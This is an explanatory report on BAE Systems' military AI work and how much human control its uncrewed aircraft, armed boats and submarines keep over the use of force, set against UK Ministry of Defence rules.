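# BAE Systems on military AI, autonomy and human control of weapons

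## The company, its AI work and the rules it works under

BAE Systems plc is a British arms manufacturer, and the trade outlet Defence Online calls it the UK's largest defence company. It builds nuclear-powered submarines, frigates, armoured vehicles and artillery, helps to build the Eurofighter Typhoon, and owns 37.5% of the missile maker MBDA. Sales reached £30.7 billion in 2025, with 43% from the United States, 27% from the UK, 12% from the rest of Europe and 9% from Saudi Arabia, according to BAE Systems' *Annual Report 2025* (2026). By June 2026 the company employed 112,400 people and had an order backlog of £84.0 billion, about two and three-quarter years of sales at the 2025 rate. It depends on government orders, and BAE Systems' *Half-yearly Report 2026* (2026) ties the backlog to long-term programmes with government customers. Orders have kept rising since, reaching £33 billion for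 the year by mid-November, against a little over £27 billion a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *BAE Systems Lifts Cash Flow Guidance Again as Defense Spending Fuels Orders* (2026).

BAE Systems now makes uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines that rely increasingly on artificial intelligence. BAE says that people must keep control of decisions to use force. To judge whether its products are consistent with that statement, readers need to know who inside the company builds them, what "autonomy" and "control" mean in this field, and what the British government requires of its suppliers.

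### Where the AI work sits

None of the five sectors in BAE's accounts is an AI business, so its AI work is spread across the company. BAE Systems reports that Air, the largest sector, had £9.3 billion of sales and 30,600 staff in 2025. Air includes FalconWorks, a research and development unit for future air systems, and the company's share of the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), a project with Italy and Japan to develop a crewed fighter. In July 2026 the company unveiled Brontanax, an uncrewed combat aircraft from its site at Warton in Lancashire.

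Digital Intelligence, a UK-based business, does data analysis and sells cyber and intelligence software to national security bodies and central government. It shares the Cyber & Intelligence sector with an American business, Intelligence & Security. The sector is the smallest of the company's five, with sales of £2.4 billion, or roughly 8% of the group total. Not all of Digital Intelligence's output is software. BAE Systems attributed the sector's higher profit in the first half of 2026 to Digital Intelligence and to a bigger contribution from Kirintec, a British maker of electronic countermeasures against drones and roadside bombs. From January 2027 the company will stop reporting Cyber & Intelligence as a sector and divide its results between two others, Platforms & Services and Maritime, which will make it harder for outsiders to see what BAE earns from this kind of work.

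FAST Labs, the research arm of the US subsidiary BAE Systems, Inc., does work for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The parent company expects its mainly American electronics sector to benefit in the long term from strengths that include autonomous platforms.

BAE spent about £0.4 billion of its own money on research and development in 2025, a little over 1% of sales. Cressida Hogg, the chair, told shareholders in the annual report that the board was disbanding its Innovation and Technology Committee and that the full board would take over its discussions. More directors will therefore hear about AI, but no smaller group of them will focus on technology.

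### Autonomy, and where the human stands

An automated machine performs tasks that people have specified in advance, while an autonomous one can respond to situations that nobody programmed it for, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for members of Parliament. Autonomy is therefore a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) adds that people may be able to predict what such a system will do overall but not its individual actions, which matters a good deal for weapons.

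An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. For example, if a ship's gun tracks incoming missiles by radar but a sailor must approve each burst of fire, there is a human "in the loop". If the gun fires by itself while the sailor watches and can stop it, the human is "on the loop". The gun then fires unless the sailor intervenes, so how much control the sailor has depends on how much time there is to intervene.

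Both phrases apply to particular functions rather than whole vehicles. An aircraft may plan its route, avoid storms and find a target by itself but still need a person's approval to fire. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology found in 2022 that uncrewed offensive weapons could technically make firing decisions alone, but armed forces did not use them that way, apart from a few contested reports of such use.

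The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) includes a five-step scale for autonomy in general but gives no examples of the steps. The examples in the table are illustrative, and specialists disagree about where some real systems belong.

| Step | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human operated | A person controls the machine throughout | A small drone under remote control |
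| 2. Operator assistance | The system helps, and the operator acts | A machine-learning tool that British soldiers tried in Estonia in 2021 to speed up their planning |
| 3. Task autonomy | The operator starts a pre-set task, and the system completes it independently | An underwater vehicle that looks for mines and navigates by its own sonar |
| 4. Conditional autonomy | The operator selects an action, and the system performs it under supervision in specified conditions | Phalanx, an air-defence gun in British service, firing automatically at incoming missiles while its crew watches |
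| 5. Highly autonomous | The system makes its own decisions within goals that people set | A hypothetical aircraft with orders to find the radars in an area, which chooses its own route and sensors |

BAE uses the term "goal-based autonomy" for systems that receive an aim from an operator and work out the steps themselves. These systems belong near the top of this scale. A system's position is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because the scale measures how much the system decides but not what it decides about. An unarmed survey aircraft at step five, for example, ranks above a gun at step four. A machine can also change position when its operators switch modes.

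In its summary, the UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons expressed surprise that the UK had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon and asked the government to adopt two. The government declined to adopt either definition; their wording appears in the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). A weapon system is "fully" autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force and needs nothing more from its operator. "Partially" autonomous systems make some of the decisions themselves, to varying degrees, in critical functions such as identifying or engaging a target.

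Whether a weapon counts as fully autonomous depends on the definition, as a missile already in British service shows. According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, operators can program MBDA's Dual Mode Brimstone to search a chosen area, then identify, track and strike vehicles there using its own sensor data. On a plain reading of the committee's test, a Brimstone in that mode is "fully" autonomous. Yet in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), its main policy statement on military AI, the UK Ministry of Defence said the UK had no fully autonomous weapon systems and no intention of developing any. The two positions are compatible only because the ministry defines the term more narrowly, as a weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets "without context-appropriate human involvement". Someone who sets the search area and decides when to launch can provide that involvement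 beforehand.

### What the ministry demands, and of whom

British weapons must therefore have context-appropriate human involvement, a standard that sets no fixed level of control. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts control through real-time supervision or through limits that people place on a system in advance. It argues that constant supervision can be a handicap, for example when a ship is under attack from hypersonic missiles and its defences may have to open fire faster than a person could react. In its 2024 reply to the Lords, the ministry added that an engagement at sea might justify more autonomy than one in a crowded city.

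The reply also counts judgements made throughout a weapon's life as human involvement. Qualified people make these judgements during testing, operator training, the setting of limits, the attack itself and the investigation afterwards. The reply says some of these people work outside the ministry, which arguably makes a contractor's engineers part of the system of control. There is a reasonable case for including them, because a badly tested weapon is hard to control even with an attentive operator. But an outsider who learns that a weapon has "context-appropriate" human involvement still does not know whether anyone approves each shot.

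Around this standard stand the five ethical principles of 2022, which cover all of the ministry's AI, from office software to weapons:

- Human-centricity: the ministry must assess the effects of a system on people, including the targets of military action.
- Responsibility: identifiable people must answer for what the system does, with clearly defined means of control.
- Understanding: those who work with the system must understand it and its outputs well enough for their role.
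- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must work to reduce unintended harms, including any that appear as the system learns or moves to a new use.
- Reliability: the system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The UK Ministry of Defence notes that responsibility may extend to the outside companies that build or integrate a system. Nick Colosimo, an engineering fellow at BAE, sat on the ethics panel that advised on the ministry's AI principles. Richard Moyes of Article 36, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, was also a member. The panel had no decision-making power and was not involved in the ministry's policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

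The UK Ministry of Defence turned the principles into working instructions in November 2024 with JSP 936, a Joint Service Publication, or internal rulebook. The directive is addressed to the ministry's own staff and reaches BAE indirectly, through what they write into contracts and ask for as evidence. Staff must make suppliers demonstrate that they are competent to deliver AI that people can trust for its intended use. For a machine-learning model that affects safety, suppliers must show suitable staff, processes and experience, and provide evidence for the safety case. A supplier that builds on commercial or open-source software must give compelling reasons why this does not undermine confidence in the result. The origin of all training and test data must also be documented, with proof that its use is legal and ethical. Other points are less strict, and contracts "should" consider long-term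 access to data, algorithms and models, and who owns them.

Further duties fall on the project as a whole, though much of the evidence would presumably have to come from the company that wrote the software:

- The project must state where human involvement occurs and who is accountable, for each agreed use, and must look again if the use changes.
- It must analyse the division of work between people and AI in every mode, so that people remain in control of the system's effects and accountable for them.
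- It must test the AI across the full range of conditions it is meant for, including the edges, and show that it behaves safely when it meets inputs from outside that range.

AI used to apply physical force, which the military calls "kinetic effects", receives special attention, and the riskiest projects may need a minister's approval. Every new weapon also goes through a separate legal review to check that it complies with the law of armed conflict.

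The UK Ministry of Defence recognises that some AI applications may be unable to meet every requirement of the directive, in which case staff may "tailor" the rules after assessing the extra risk. It also accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning system, and it relies on testing to establish how the system performs overall. This is a considerable concession for a weapon, because testing can show how often a system mistakes a lorry for a launcher but may not help an investigator establish why it did so on a particular day.

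A year into the directive, the UK Ministry of Defence's October progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), described implementation as "at a formative stage". Each of the ministry's component organisations had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, who makes a yearly statement backed by evidence. These officers praised some suppliers as exceptionally conscientious. They also reported a growing need for suppliers to demonstrate clear compliance with legal and ethical rules, and a pressing need for more consistent contract terms. Their most significant shared problem was a shortage of qualified staff, and the ministry admitted that some of its organisations lacked the maturity to be what it calls intelligent customers. This is a problem because the system depends on the customer to ask the right questions, and a company of BAE's size may well know more about its software than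 the officials who have to check it.

British rules matter even less once a product goes abroad, and nearly three-quarters of BAE's sales are to customers outside the UK. BAE Systems' *Human Rights Statement 2026* (2026) explains that governments must authorise exports of controlled goods before a sale can proceed. When British-developed AI goes to an international partner, the UK Ministry of Defence asks only that the responsible senior officer "should" be satisfied "as far as possible" that its use would fit British policy. Much of what BAE sells overseas never comes before such an officer, because its American business develops and builds it for the American government.

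## Combat aircraft from Taranis to Tempest and Brontanax

BAE has worked on uncrewed combat aircraft for about 20 years, and in that time its engineers have moved the point at which a person decides to attack. Their designs show that the phrase "human control" can cover very different arrangements. With Taranis, a one-off experimental jet that first flew in 2013, a commander on the ground was to look at a picture of each target and approve it. In a concept that BAE described in 2026, which exists only in a simulator, a fighter pilot marks out an area of sky and authorises drones to attack whatever enters it.

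### Taranis

Taranis was a stealthy uncrewed aircraft about the size of BAE's Hawk trainer. BAE built it to help the Ministry of Defence decide whether to buy aircraft that could spend long periods deep in hostile territory. Work began under a late-2006 contract. The ministry unveiled the aircraft at Warton in July 2010, when Nigel Whitehead of BAE said it had taken three and a half years to make, according to the ministry's *New Taranis combat aircraft thunders into view*. BAE led the project and developed the autonomy with QinetiQ, a British defence technology company.

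Taranis first flew on 10 August 2013, for 15 minutes. BAE had originally planned flight tests for 2009, and at the unveiling the Ministry of Defence expected them in 2011. The ministry's *First flight trials of Taranis aircraft* put the cost at £185 million, shared by government and industry. By 2016 they had spent just over £200 million and were likely to spend another £40 million, according to AIN's *Taranis Flight Test Details Described*, an aviation news report on a talk by three BAE staff.

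Christopher Allam, then BAE's project director, explained the intended strike mission in AFCEA's *Cyberjet Prepares For Smart Soaring*, published while programmers were still writing the software. Jon Wiggall, the flight test manager, described the finished system in the talk that AIN reported. The table combines the two accounts.

| Stage | What the aircraft does | What a person does | Flown or intended |
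|---|---|---|---|
| Departure and transit | Takes off and follows waypoints that set its speed, height and turns | Plans the route and supervises | Flown; the second flight had 47 waypoints |
| Search | Picks its own path inside a fixed box of airspace and looks for targets such as vehicles or aircraft shelters | Sets the box and the criteria for a target | Flown; testers inserted surprise missile threats to see whether it would avoid them |
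| Request | Sends an image of a possible target to the ground station | The mission commander approves or refuses | Wiggall described the function, but AIN does not make clear how much of it the team flew |
| Attack | Sets up its own attack run | Has already given approval | Intended |
| Afterwards | Assesses the damage, attacks again if necessary and flies home | Authorises any second attack | Intended, apart from the flight home |

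Neither the ministry's announcement, nor BAE Systems' page *Taranis*, nor AIN's report of the talk mentions the release of a weapon. Claims that Taranis delivered weapons autonomously therefore need better evidence than these first-hand accounts. The record is incomplete, though, because the BAE speakers did not have the ministry's permission to discuss a third phase of flights, which ended in August 2015.

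Taranis demonstrated fairly narrow autonomy. It entered and left its autonomous mode at waypoints that people had chosen in advance, and for the rest of a flight it followed its programmed route much as an airliner on autopilot does. The team switched on the backup manual mode for 90 seconds to check that it worked. At least 11 people watched the aircraft from the ground station: a mission commander, a pilot, four other operators and engineers, and five specialists.

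BAE intended the aircraft to have what Allam called "variable autonomy", in which operators could control it closely during some parts of a mission and only supervise it during others. The aircraft might stream live sensor data to the ground, or transmit only when necessary, to save bandwidth or stay hidden. A stealthy aircraft is easier to find if it transmits all the time, which is a strong practical reason to let it operate without constant supervision.

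At the 2016 Farnborough air show, BAE displayed a scenario in which a simulated drone went silent, found surface-to-air missile sites and compared their positions with data it had received earlier from a radar aircraft. It then renewed contact so that a commander could review the target and give permission. This keeps a human in the loop, but the attack depends on a radio link at that point. An enemy who could jam the link could protect the target, since Wiggall said Taranis would attack only with approval. Any air force that worries about jamming therefore has an incentive to give approval earlier.

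### "Able to think for itself"

The ministry anticipated objections to Taranis and promised at the 2010 unveiling that trained military crews on the ground would control any such aircraft in service "at all times".

Peers questioned that position on 26 March 2013, a few months before Taranis's first flight. Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013) records that Lord Harris of Haringey asked about Mantis, a long-endurance BAE drone that had flown in 2009, and quoted BAE's website describing it as "Able to fly by itself, able to think for itself". Harris, who declared an interest as an adviser to the rival manufacturer Lockheed Martin, asked whether the government saw a difference between a remotely operated drone and a machine that fires with no human intervention.

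Lord Astor of Hever, the defence minister who answered, agreed that there was one. He said the ministry had started Mantis in 2008 as a jointly funded demonstrator but was no longer involved. He also said it did not intend to develop systems that operate without human intervention. Later in the exchange he said that the operation of weapons would "always—always—be under human control".

That assurance, despite its "always", did not require anyone to approve each shot. Astor had already told the House that some naval defences could operate in automatic mode, with sailors setting the parameters. The government was therefore counting limits set in advance as human involvement nine years before it adopted the standard of context-appropriate human involvement.

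BAE's slogan was misleading in a different way, because the website didn't explain what it meant. Wiggall used almost the same words about Taranis, saying that in autonomous mode it "thinks for itself", but then explained that this meant navigating and searching inside a box. BAE was promoting independence to customers while the government was promising Parliament that humans would stay in control, and a phrase as vague as "think for itself" made it hard to tell whether the two conflicted.

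Astor also said that an entirely uncrewed force was unlikely, because combat between fighters was too complex and fast-changing for remote control. BAE now proposes to send drones into that kind of combat, and it addresses the problem of remote control by having the pilot delegate tasks to them instead of steering them.

### Tempest: AI around a pilot

No operational version of Taranis followed. Britain and France spent £120 million on a joint study of an uncrewed successor, with BAE and the French manufacturer Dassault among the companies involved, and promised about $1 billion each for the next phase. That collaboration lapsed, and from 2018 Britain put its main effort into a crewed fighter, Tempest, which became part of GCAP.

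BAE takes part in GCAP through Edgewing, a company it owns in equal thirds with Leonardo of Italy and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement Co. In its results for 2025, BAE Systems (2026) said that Edgewing would be accountable for the design and development of the aircraft. Kington (2026), in *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*, reported that the three governments gave Edgewing an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion on 3 July 2026. The contract pays for completing the concept and assessment phase and for more detailed design. Britain had held up the deal, to Japan's annoyance, by delaying its defence investment plan, and the partners had kept work going with a £686 million stopgap. The plan eventually committed £8.6 billion over four years. The partners aim to deliver the fighter by 2035.

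Jennings (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, described AI and autonomy as central to both Tempest and the drones meant to accompany it. The planners want software to sort the mass of data from the aircraft's sensors, advise the pilot and help direct uncrewed aircraft, but for Tempest itself this is still only a plan. Sampson (2026) reported in *Tempest demonstrator in final assembly as GCAP engine nears ground test* that a flying demonstrator was in final assembly in August 2026. The RAF reported that pilots had by then flown the demonstrator more than a hundred times in a simulator, and that BAE engineers had used automatic coding to produce safety-critical software in days instead of weeks. Those trials concern how the jet flies and provide little evidence about how AI would perform in combat.

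BAE has gone further with the Typhoon, which it is using to develop ideas for Tempest. In 2025 it tested Rattlesnaq, a Swedish AI product, in a Typhoon simulator (Janes, 2025). Rattlesnaq models enemy missiles and shows the pilot where the aircraft can fly without coming within their range, according to Defence Industry Europe's *BAE Systems tests Avioniq's Rattlesnaq AI system*. Although pilots can ignore this guidance, under pressure they may have little choice but to trust it, so an error in the model could be dangerous.

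The software that sorts sensor data may affect human control, because a pilot can only judge the contacts it displays. BAE may not write much of this software, since Kington expects Edgewing to pass contracts to a separate consortium that manages the fighter's electronics.

### Brontanax

BAE unveiled Brontanax at Farnborough on 22 July 2026. It is a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet built to fly with crewed fighters, and is again about the size of a Hawk. BAE exhibited a full-scale model but had already assembled a prototype at Warton. FalconWorks had been developing the aircraft in secret since 2022. More than 500 employees and 75 British companies had taken part, according to BAE Systems' *First British Designed Collaborative Combat Aircraft Unveiled*.

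BAE has paid for Brontanax entirely itself, which is unusual for a combat aircraft. Young (2026), in *UK’s BAE enters uncrewed fighter competition with ‘Brontanax’*, reported for Reuters that the sum runs to hundreds of millions of pounds and quoted the chief executive, Charles Woodburn, as saying that BAE had "put our money where our mouth is". The aircraft has not flown, but BAE is aiming for 70% to 80% of a fighter's capabilities at less than 25% of the cost, or around $25 million each. The dollar figure depends on the assumed price of a Typhoon. TWZ's *Brontanax Fighter Drone Is The UK’s Big Leap Into Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) assumed $115 million and arrived at about $28.5 million per drone.

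BAE intends Brontanax to jam enemy electronics and strike targets in the air and on the ground. Company officials told TWZ that its internal bay was compatible with every weapon in RAF service. Inside Unmanned Systems' *BAE Bets on Sovereignty, Unveils Brontanax Loyal Wingman to British Military* noted one exception, the five-metre Storm Shadow cruise missile. That leaves the long-range Meteor air-to-air missile, Paveway II guided bombs and Brimstone, a missile that can search an area for vehicles by itself. Operators could in principle delegate two decisions by arming Brontanax with Brimstone, letting the aircraft work out where to launch and the missile pick what to hit. BAE has not said it plans to use them together in this way.

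Brontanax has a tight timetable. BAE planned to power up the prototype by the end of September 2026 and then begin ground trials, according to Aerospace Testing International (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems reported that it would first fly by the second quarter of 2027, whereas Shephard's *FIA 2026* (2026) put flight trials in the second half of that year. The Aviationist's *BAE Systems Unveils Brontanax, UK’s First Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) expected it to fly alongside a Typhoon by the end of 2027, and BAE hopes to take it to a NATO exercise that year. The company says it could enter service before the end of the decade. Some scepticism is reasonable because Taranis flew about four years later than BAE first planned, although this time BAE already had a complete aircraft when it announced the dates.

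Nobody has ordered Brontanax for front-line use. Wes Streeting, the defence secretary, said that Britain would adopt it as an "operational concept demonstrator". Jennings (2026), in *Farnborough 2026*, reported that its flights would inform the RAF's Storm Fighter programme, which should produce a usable aircraft around the turn of the decade. The government announced Storm Fighter on 16 July 2026 with £300 million, which would buy about 16 aircraft at the target price if none of it went on development. Jennings (2026), in *RAF launches StormFighter CCA effort to become ‘Europe's first sixth-generation air force’*, reported that BAE is one of several companies competing for the programme. Britain has abandoned a project of this kind before, cancelling the RAF's Mosquito drone in 2022.

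BAE suffered a setback in November. The Royal Navy wants to operate an uncrewed jet from one of its two aircraft carriers in 2027, and BAE's publicity for Brontanax had included an animation of the drone taking off from a carrier. But the navy will use Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue for the trials, according to *Royal Navy to fly Northrop's Talon Blue CCA from carrier in 2027* (Chapman, 2026). The navy could still order Brontanax later, but it will try an American aircraft first.

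BAE's Australian business supplies control and autonomy systems for a competing aircraft, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, according to Defence Blog's *Ghost Bat gets autonomy backbone from BAE Systems*. The Ghost Bat first flew in February 2021, could be in Australian service by 2028 and has already fired an air-to-air missile in a test. BAE's equipment helps to control the aircraft and keep it safe, but this does not mean that its software had any part in choosing the target. BAE therefore has some practical experience with armed CCAs even though Brontanax has not flown, and that experience comes from a programme outside British rules.

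Woodburn told Reuters that customers in Europe and the Middle East could follow a British order for Brontanax and that some had already shown interest. Those customers' armed forces would decide how much to delegate to the aircraft.

### What the pilot would control

BAE Systems promises on its web page about CCAs that the aircraft will work "with meaningful human command and control retained throughout". A Typhoon pilot or a mission commander on the ground would command Brontanax.

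BAE has said very little about what happens between a command and an attack. TWZ reported that at the unveiling the company gave no details of the autonomy system or of how much the aircraft could do without human control. Inside Unmanned Systems mentioned "goal-based autonomy" but did not say which decisions that covers. The autonomy entry on BAE Systems' product page, *Brontanax*, is one sentence about the company's 25 years of experience. Some secrecy is understandable, since an enemy who knew exactly when the aircraft needed permission could exploit the delay. But BAE has not said whether a person approves each target, which it could do without revealing much about performance.

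The wording of the promise also leaves the question open, because "command" in military use includes giving orders that subordinates carry out on their own. A pilot who tells four drones to defend an area is commanding them, whether or not the pilot has to give approval before they fire.

Trials provide somewhat better evidence. In September 2025 BAE and QinetiQ announced the results of Project Hera, a set of simulator trials at Warton. The trials linked a simulated Typhoon with a swarm of QinetiQ's Banshee drones, a T-150 cargo drone from BAE's subsidiary Malloy, and simulated command and electronic surveillance systems. The aircraft exchanged messages over simulated military data links, including Link 16, which NATO forces already use. The trials aimed to check that these different machines could connect and work together, that the pilot's controls were usable and that goal-based autonomy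 functioned, according to BAE Systems' *Crewed and uncrewed aircraft come together for synthetic demonstration* (2025).

BAE called the trials successful but released no measurements, such as how many drones one pilot could manage or how often the pilot misunderstood what the drones were doing. Its announcement describes no simulated attack, so Hera is better evidence about communication and workload than about the use of force. BAE wanted to move on to live flights but said these depended on talks with customers. Jennings, in *BAE Systems, QinetiQ test Eurofighter's control of UAVs*, expected real-world testing in 2026. When BAE briefed reporters in July 2026, the QinetiQ work they heard about was still the simulated trial.

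That briefing contained the clearest public account of how BAE thinks a pilot might use armed drones. Andrew Mallery-Blythe, a former RAF pilot who manages operational requirements for the Typhoon at BAE, described a simulated battle off the east coast of Scotland. *Typhoons Paired With CCA Fighter Drones Armed With Meteor Missiles* (Newdick, 2026) reports his description in detail. Two Typhoons stayed about 114 miles from the enemy. Four drones flew ahead, less than half that distance from the enemy, because losing them would matter less. Before the hostile aircraft arrived, the pilot drew a "kill box" on the cockpit display. The pilot then pressed a button on the screen to authorise the drones to "engage anything that enters that kill box". The drones began to fire their weapons, including Meteors.

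With Taranis, the commander was to judge a particular target after seeing an image of it, whereas the pilot in this concept judges an area before the targets are in it. The human has moved from in the loop to on the loop, and even that description fits only if the pilot can call off an attack once the box is active. Newdick's account does not mention a way to cancel, or explain how the drones would recognise a friendly jet or an airliner that strayed into the box. BAE was presenting a concept rather than a finished design, and a real system would presumably have to address both points.

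There is a reasonable case for the kill box. Fighters move much faster than the vehicles and shelters Taranis was to look for, and a patch of sky over the sea during a war is likely to contain fewer civilians than a town. A pilot who knows which aircraft are flying where may be able to draw a box that only an enemy would enter. The ministry's standard allows this kind of reasoning.

Speed alone does not justify broad permission, however. Two aircraft 50 miles apart, closing at a combined 1,200 miles per hour, take two and a half minutes to meet. Missiles shorten that time considerably, but there might still be enough to approve one target, though perhaps not six. Mallery-Blythe cited workload as the reason: a single pilot cannot closely control several drones while flying a fighter, and the RAF has been retiring its two-seat Typhoons. To that extent, the case for broad permission depends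 on how many people the air force puts in the cockpit and how many drones it gives each of them. The ground commander whom BAE offers as an alternative controller would not also be flying a fighter, and might be able to approve targets one by one while the radio link held.

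## Autonomous boats, submarines and small drones

BAE's kill box exists only in a simulator, but its Nautomate control system has been used with a real gun at sea. In a trial, it steered a fast patrol boat and hit a target with a heavy machine gun after a person had approved the attack. BAE sells Nautomate for small and medium-sized boats and submarines, and the same core software runs Herne, an uncrewed submarine that BAE says could carry torpedoes. A submarine is much harder to contact than a boat, so the kind of approval used in the gun trial may not work under water.

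### The P38 trial

BAE Systems' *Innovators*, a collection of articles about the company's research, has the fullest account of the trial. Engineers fitted Nautomate to a P38, a 14-metre boat with a top speed of 60 knots, made by the Omani company Der'a. BAE wanted to show that it could quickly automate a boat that wasn't designed for it. The team took the equipment to another country, installed it within days and then travelled to a firing range several hours from shore.

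In one of the trial's two scenarios, the P38 patrolled an area, identified a simulated threat vessel by itself and pursued it. In the other, Nautomate worked with a Seahawk remote weapon station carrying a .50 calibre machine gun. A remote weapon station is a gun mount that an operator or a computer aims and fires through sensors and controls. The coxswain had to identify the target as a threat and give permission, after which the weapon station could "fire at will – on only that agreed target", according to the project lead.

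The system hit the target from about one kilometre away. A former Royal Marine operating the weapon station manually had to get within about 500 metres to hit it directly, and used significantly more ammunition.

This is a promising result for aim. A gunner on a fast boat in rough water has to allow for the movement of both the boat and the target, a kind of calculation computers do well. The team repeated the live firing on a second day, so the result was probably not a fluke. But BAE compared the system with only one person, and its account omits the number of shots, the proportion that hit, the size of the target and whether it was moving. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how large the advantage is or whether it would hold against a boat trying to get away.

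Accurate aim does not help to tell an attacker from a bystander. The coxswain made that judgement in the live firing, but the software made it on the patrol. BAE does not explain how the software recognised the threat, whether there were innocent boats nearby or how often it chose the wrong one. Nautomate's cameras can sort what they see into 14 main categories, including sailing boats, passenger ships, naval vessels and motor boats, according to the brochure BAE Systems' *Nautomate®*. These categories describe types of vessel, not their crews' intentions, so a suicide bomber's boat and a family's could both be classed as motor boats.

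BAE saw a market for the P38 boat in the Gulf. The National's *High speed armed drone boats ready to protect offshore oilfields* (2023) described plans for armed P38s to defend oil platforms against drones and suicide boats, and reported interest from Saudi Arabia, Oman and the United Arab Emirates.

Together, the patrol and the live firing included all the main functions of an autonomous weapon system: finding a vessel, classing it as a threat and shooting at it. BAE kept them apart, and the coxswain gave approval before any shot. Nothing in the company's account suggests the software needed this approval for technical reasons. It looks like a rule the designers chose, and another customer might want a different one.

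Whether the coxswain was "in the loop" depends on what counts as one use of force. The coxswain approved the target, but the weapon station then controlled when the gun fired. If the people on the target boat had surrendered partway through the engagement, someone would have had to stop the gun. Nautomate has an emergency stop, but BAE does not say whether it stops the weapon as well as the boat.

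BAE had tested a Seahawk mount on an earlier autonomous boat, the P950, in firing trials in February 2019. The P950's weapon stayed "firmly under a human operator's control", according to Naval News' *BAE Systems Completes P950 RIB USV Trials with MSI RWS*, and the operator made the final decision on engagement and targeting. On the P38, a person still chose the target, but the machine could then do more on its own. BAE's aircraft designs have gone much further in the same direction.

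The trial may be older than the press coverage suggests. *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 2026) reported it on 19 November 2026, but Sara Thurman, BAE's head of future products for maritime and land defence, had mentioned "live firings" with Nautomate in a briefing at the DSEI trade show in September 2025 (BAE Systems, *The Underwater Battlespace*, 2025). At the same show, Herne's project manager, Nick Martin, said the company had recently fitted a .50 calibre gun to a fast boat (Saxena, *Herne Makes Waves at DSEI 2025*, 2025). If both meant the P38, BAE waited more than a year to publish its results. The work must have moved quickly before that, because in early 2024 the P38 system was still focused on non-lethal ways to stop a vessel, such as firing a cable to foul its propeller (Shephard, *World Defense Show 2024*, 2024).

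### What Nautomate may do alone

BAE offers Nautomate at five levels of autonomy, from 0 to 4, which do not match the five steps on the ministry's scale. At level 3 the software runs a whole mission and involves a person only in the more complex or critical decisions. At level 4 it can carry out complex missions without human oversight. BAE specialises in these top two levels, for missions that are long or fast-moving, or where communications may fail.

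The same brochure lists remotely operated weapons among the equipment that Nautomate can work with, but does not say whether a customer could use a weapon at level 4. BAE could clarify this, for instance by stating that any use of a weapon is a "critical decision" that always requires a person.

The brochure has more detail about safety at sea. Nautomate can keep a vessel inside a permitted area, follow a set procedure if it loses contact and make an emergency stop. BAE keeps these functions physically separate from the rest of the system so that customers can add new capabilities without repeating the safety checks. This design is sensible for preventing collisions, but it does not show that a newly added gun will fire at the right target.

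Customers can also change what Nautomate does by buying, commissioning or writing software plug-ins, which control mission-specific behaviour. BAE puts sensitive functions into plug-ins partly so that export controls on those functions do not affect the core product. In principle, a foreign navy could buy the core product and write its own plug-in for dealing with suspicious boats. BAE's views on human control might then have little effect on how the finished system behaved.

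### Herne

Navies are interested in extra-large uncrewed submarines because crewed ones are expensive and in short supply. An uncrewed submarine needs no food or air, and nobody aboard dies if it sinks. It can watch a harbour, guard seabed cables, lay mines or listen for other submarines.

Herne is 12 metres long and fits into a standard 40-foot shipping container. BAE is paying for its development and working with Cellula Robotics, a Canadian company whose Solus-XR vehicle was the basis for the first version. That version first dived 11 months after engineering work began, according to European Security & Defence's *Growing affordable mass in the underwater battlespace* (2025). Its batteries lasted two or three days at low speed. BAE also plans to offer a hydrogen fuel cell, which would give Herne a range of about 5,000 kilometres at 3 knots, according to Naval News' *More details on UK’s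 Herne XLAUV demonstrations* (2024). That journey would take more than five weeks.

BAE demonstrated Herne off the south coast of England in November 2024 and invited observers from ten countries. Herne ran a spying mission six times over two weeks. It entered a harbour under water, changed its route to avoid nets, raised a mast with cameras, identified a "hostile target" and sent back its data when it was safe. It also classified ships by type and followed an inflatable boat.

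BAE Systems' *British engineers successfully demonstrate UK’s first autonomous extra large submarine* (2024) called the mission "pre-programmed", which sounds less autonomous than "goal-based", the term used in the trade press. Both descriptions could be true if people planned the mission and the software worked out how to get around the nets. The trial is reasonable evidence that Herne can navigate and observe without help, but weak evidence that it can recognise an enemy, because the published accounts do not explain what made the target hostile.

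#### Asking permission under water

A commander on land cannot watch a live picture from a submerged Herne and approve each action, because seawater absorbs most radio signals within metres. Sound travels much further, but it takes about half a minute to cover 50 kilometres, carries little data and can reveal the sender's position. A submarine can raise a mast and use radio, but an enemy may then see the mast or detect the signal.

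BAE Systems' *Exploiting the underwater battlespace* describes a "critical capability gap" in underwater networks, particularly at depth. Tim O'Neill of BAE said at the 2025 briefing that most underwater data is available only after a mission has finished. The company is trying to improve this, and in December 2024 it demonstrated a network that passed data along a chain of acoustic, optical and radio links. Such a network might carry a request for permission to attack, but only where the equipment was already in place.

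BAE also presents Herne's ability to work without contact as a selling point. Thurman told the briefing that when Herne went out of communication, "we trusted it to perform", and that it did so every time. O'Neill had earlier told European Security & Defence that BAE's contribution to the vessel included "the trust in the autonomy, with no human-in-the-loop". O'Neill was talking about the vessel as a whole, not about firing weapons, and a submarine that needed human approval for every turn would be useless. But BAE hopes to arm Herne, which makes the phrase awkward for a company that promises human control.

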